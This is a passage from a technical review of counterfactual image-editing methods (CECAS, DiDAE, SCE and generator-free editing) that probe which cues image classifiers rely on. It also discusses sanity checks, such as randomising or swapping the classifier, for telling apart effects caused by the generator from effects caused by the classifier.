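Their own experiment suggests that this matters. The flip rate fell steadily as they increased the penalty on smile edits, and they conclude that many of the flips under a weak penalty came from spurious shortcuts. If so, the fall in the flip rate roughly measures the classifier's reliance on those shortcuts, and is more informative than the edits that still flip the classifier. But any additional constraint can lower the flip rate. A comparison with an equally strong penalty on randomly chosen features would show how much of the fall is due to penalizing the spurious ones.

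The division into causal and spurious parts is also uncertain. CECAS assumes the two are independent, but a cue becomes spurious because it correlates with the class in the training data. If heavy make-up and blond hair usually appear together, an autoencoder that must produce independent parts may put some of the make-up into the causal part.

Qiao and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the edits, and CECAS scored higher than DiME and ACE in seven of eight tests. The grading criteria included whether the changed regions were necessary or causally relevant, so an edit that correctly exposed a spurious cue could lose marks.

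### Changing one direction at a time

*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) introduces DiDAE, a method meant to show every cue separately instead of choosing among them. A general-purpose image encoder such as CLIP turns the photograph into a list of numbers, $z$. A dictionary supplies directions in which $z$ can be changed, each ideally corresponding to one feature, such as hair colour. DiDAE moves $z$ along one direction, and a diffusion decoder turns the result into an image, using noise recovered from the original photograph to preserve everything else.

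To explain a classifier, the program first fits a linear imitation of it, $P(z) = w \cdot z$. For each direction $v_k$, it then calculates the step that reverses the imitation's score:

$$\delta = -\frac{2\, w \cdot z}{w \cdot v_k}\, v_k$$

For $3h + 2g - 4$, this approach would give one edit to $h$ and another to $g$, and so reveal both. But the formula produces a flip along every direction with nonzero weight, however small. If the score is 1 and a direction has a weight of 0.01, the step is 200 units long, far beyond anything in a real photograph.

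*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, October 2026), the extended version, corrects this. Its method moves each coefficient only as far as the highest or lowest value found in a set of real images. It can also rank the directions in a large dictionary by their effect on a classifier. An edit counts towards a direction's rank only if the decoded image flips the real classifier's prediction and re-encoding that image shows that the intended coefficient moved the right way.

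The check made a large difference for a classifier that distinguished fireboats from lifeboats. The researchers had planted a reliance on water jets in this classifier. According to the linear imitation, changing the water-jet direction would flip 444 predictions. On the decoded images, 109 predictions flipped, and 92 of those flips passed the check on the coefficient. A direction that an automatic tool had named "hertfordshire" had 309 predicted flips, the second-highest number, but only four passed. Without decoding the images, a user would have taken this direction for a major cue.

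The check still doesn't guarantee that only the intended feature changed. Suppose the linear imitation of the classifier that uses only $h$ wrongly gives $g$ some weight, which can happen when the two attributes are correlated in the data. The program tries to change $g$, the decoder changes $h$ as well, and the classifier's prediction flips because of $h$. Since the coefficient for $g$ has moved in the right direction, the program counts the flip as evidence for $g$. A stricter check would also require the other coefficients to stay nearly the same.

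This is a practical concern, because edits on ImageNet often changed too much. DiDAE found that a classifier distinguishing freight cars from passenger cars responded to railway tracks, a previously unreported cue. The direction turned out to represent a view straight down a receding track. Many of the edits recomposed the whole scene, and some removed the car.

The same example shows that sensitivity can differ from reliance. The tracks direction produced 40 flips that passed the check, but the classifier misclassified only one of the 17 real passenger cars photographed with tracks, where this shortcut should cause errors. Retraining with the edits raised average accuracy across the four combinations of class and tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%.

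DiDAE is fast because it needs no gradients. In the October tests on a blond-hair classifier, it made about 14 edits per second, while SCE, the earlier method that follows a smoothed copy of the classifier, made about one every 50 seconds. In the comparison below, DiDAE's figures are averages over four runs and SCE's come from a single run.

| Measure on the blond-hair classifier | DiDAE | SCE |
|---|---|---|
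| Share of attempts that flipped the classifier and a distilled copy | 58.9% | 96.5% |
| Diversity of two edits to the same face | 71.8% | 22.8% |
| Share of errors removed by retraining with the edits | 35.5% | 23.4% |

Bender and colleagues explain the contrast between the first and last rows using random samples, in which SCE often painted masks and textures on faces. These edits flipped both networks without changing a meaningful feature. Agreement between a classifier and its distilled copy is therefore weaker evidence of a meaningful edit than SCE's earlier results suggested. SCE did better than DiDAE on the synthetic squares, however, where its edits removed 90.6% of the errors and DiDAE's removed 77.0%.

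What counts as one feature depends on the dictionary. Bender and Morik built one for the squares without using labels. It had separate directions for the brightness of the square and of the background, but its position directions combined horizontal and vertical position. They point out that no solution is unique, since two diagonal axes describe a position just as well as a horizontal and a vertical axis. With diagonal axes, a classifier that used only a square's height would appear to respond to two features.

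A dictionary direction also differs from the classifier's mechanism. The ImageNet dictionary describes CLIP's features, but the classifiers in those tests used features from a different encoder, DINOv3. Even when the classifier and the dictionary shared an encoder, removing the gender direction from the features eliminated only 22.6% of a blond-hair classifier's errors, while retraining with decoded edits eliminated 70.6%. Bender and colleagues explain that foundation models spread a concept over several redundant directions, so deleting one leaves the others.

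### Doing without a generator

Kelly and colleagues use no generator, which avoids the problem of a second learned model. They start with a scan that the classifier classifies as healthy and find the most similar scan that it classifies as diseased. A separate procedure has already found a small set of pixels in the diseased scan that is enough for that prediction. The program gradually moves the values in a small rectangle of the healthy scan towards the values of those pixels. If the prediction doesn't flip, it tries a larger rectangle.

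On 560 brain scans, the better of two versions of the method that edits one rectangle flipped 85% of predictions within an LPIPS distance of 0.25. The diffusion model's successful edits were considerably further from the originals. On 277 photographs of skin lesions, the same version flipped 67% within a distance of 0.48, but the GAN and the diffusion model flipped more when larger changes were allowed. The distance measures favour editing one rectangle over regenerating the whole picture.

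This method has no generator that could add correlated features, and anyone can trace the new pixel values to a particular scan. But nothing keeps the edit realistic. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to find small, medically meaningless changes that make the classifier predict disease. Such an edit shows that the classifier is sensitive to the change, but it may be an adversarial example that reveals little about how the classifier treats ordinary scans. The method is also limited to the types of lesion in its collection of diseased scans.

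### Randomising or swapping the classifier

We can separate the two influences more directly by keeping the generator and replacing the classifier. If the edits look the same for a network that hasn't learned the real classes, they can't be evidence of what the trained network learned. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) describes two tests of this kind, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced for saliency maps (heat maps of important pixels). One replaces the network's weights with random values, layer by layer, and the other trains a network on randomly assigned labels.

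In 2023, Väth and colleagues ran a version of the first test on DVCE's approach, randomising all the weights of an AlexNet at once. As described earlier, no edit flipped the random network's prediction, though the robust helper still added features of the target class to some images. The random network's edits were 93% as large in L1 as those for a trained AlexNet, and their FID was almost the same (1.18 compared with 1.16). Without the helper, their LPIPS distance from the originals was about 79% of the trained network's. The process adds noise to the photograph and replaces the lost detail whatever the classifier does, so most of the measured change would occur anyway. A visible difference between a photograph and its edit is therefore not enough to show that the classifier caused that change. Comparing the edit with one made for a random network would help to identify the part that depends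 on training.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) randomised a network layer by layer to test a method that edits a photograph by following the network's gradient, without a diffusion model. With the trained network, the edits changed a picture of a junco, a small bird, towards the chosen bird classes. As more layers were randomised, the edits moved towards seemingly random targets and eventually stopped changing the picture. A method that reflects the network should behave like this, but the evidence is a visual comparison on one photograph. Nobody seems to have published a layer-by-layer test of DiME, ACE, LDCE or DiDAE, or tried random labels with a diffusion-based counterfactual method.

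Swapping in another trained classifier is a weaker test, because two classifiers may have learned the same thing. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) makes edits for one classifier and measures whether the outputs of others also change. In its example, an edit replaces a farm with a beach. If a chicken classifier also responds to the beach, the two classifiers agree only because they share a spurious cue. As a remedy, the paper proposes using several classifiers trained on different datasets.

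DiG-IN uses Stable Diffusion to search for images on which two classifiers disagree. When Augustin and colleagues kept CLIP as the first classifier and replaced the second, they found the same CLIP errors, so the errors did not depend on the choice of second classifier. Real photographs of waffles and stone bridges reproduced some of the errors, so those were not limited to generated images. The others could still depend on Stable Diffusion, which was the generator throughout.

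The reverse test keeps the classifier and swaps the generator. *GRAIL* (2026) allows this for time series, such as sensor readings, with three generators to choose from, including a diffusion model. It warns that a more powerful generator can raise an explanation's measured faithfulness while making that measure less meaningful. It therefore checks how often real observations fall within the generator's predicted ranges. The predictions were poorly calibrated on the same groups of data where the explanations had scored as most faithful.
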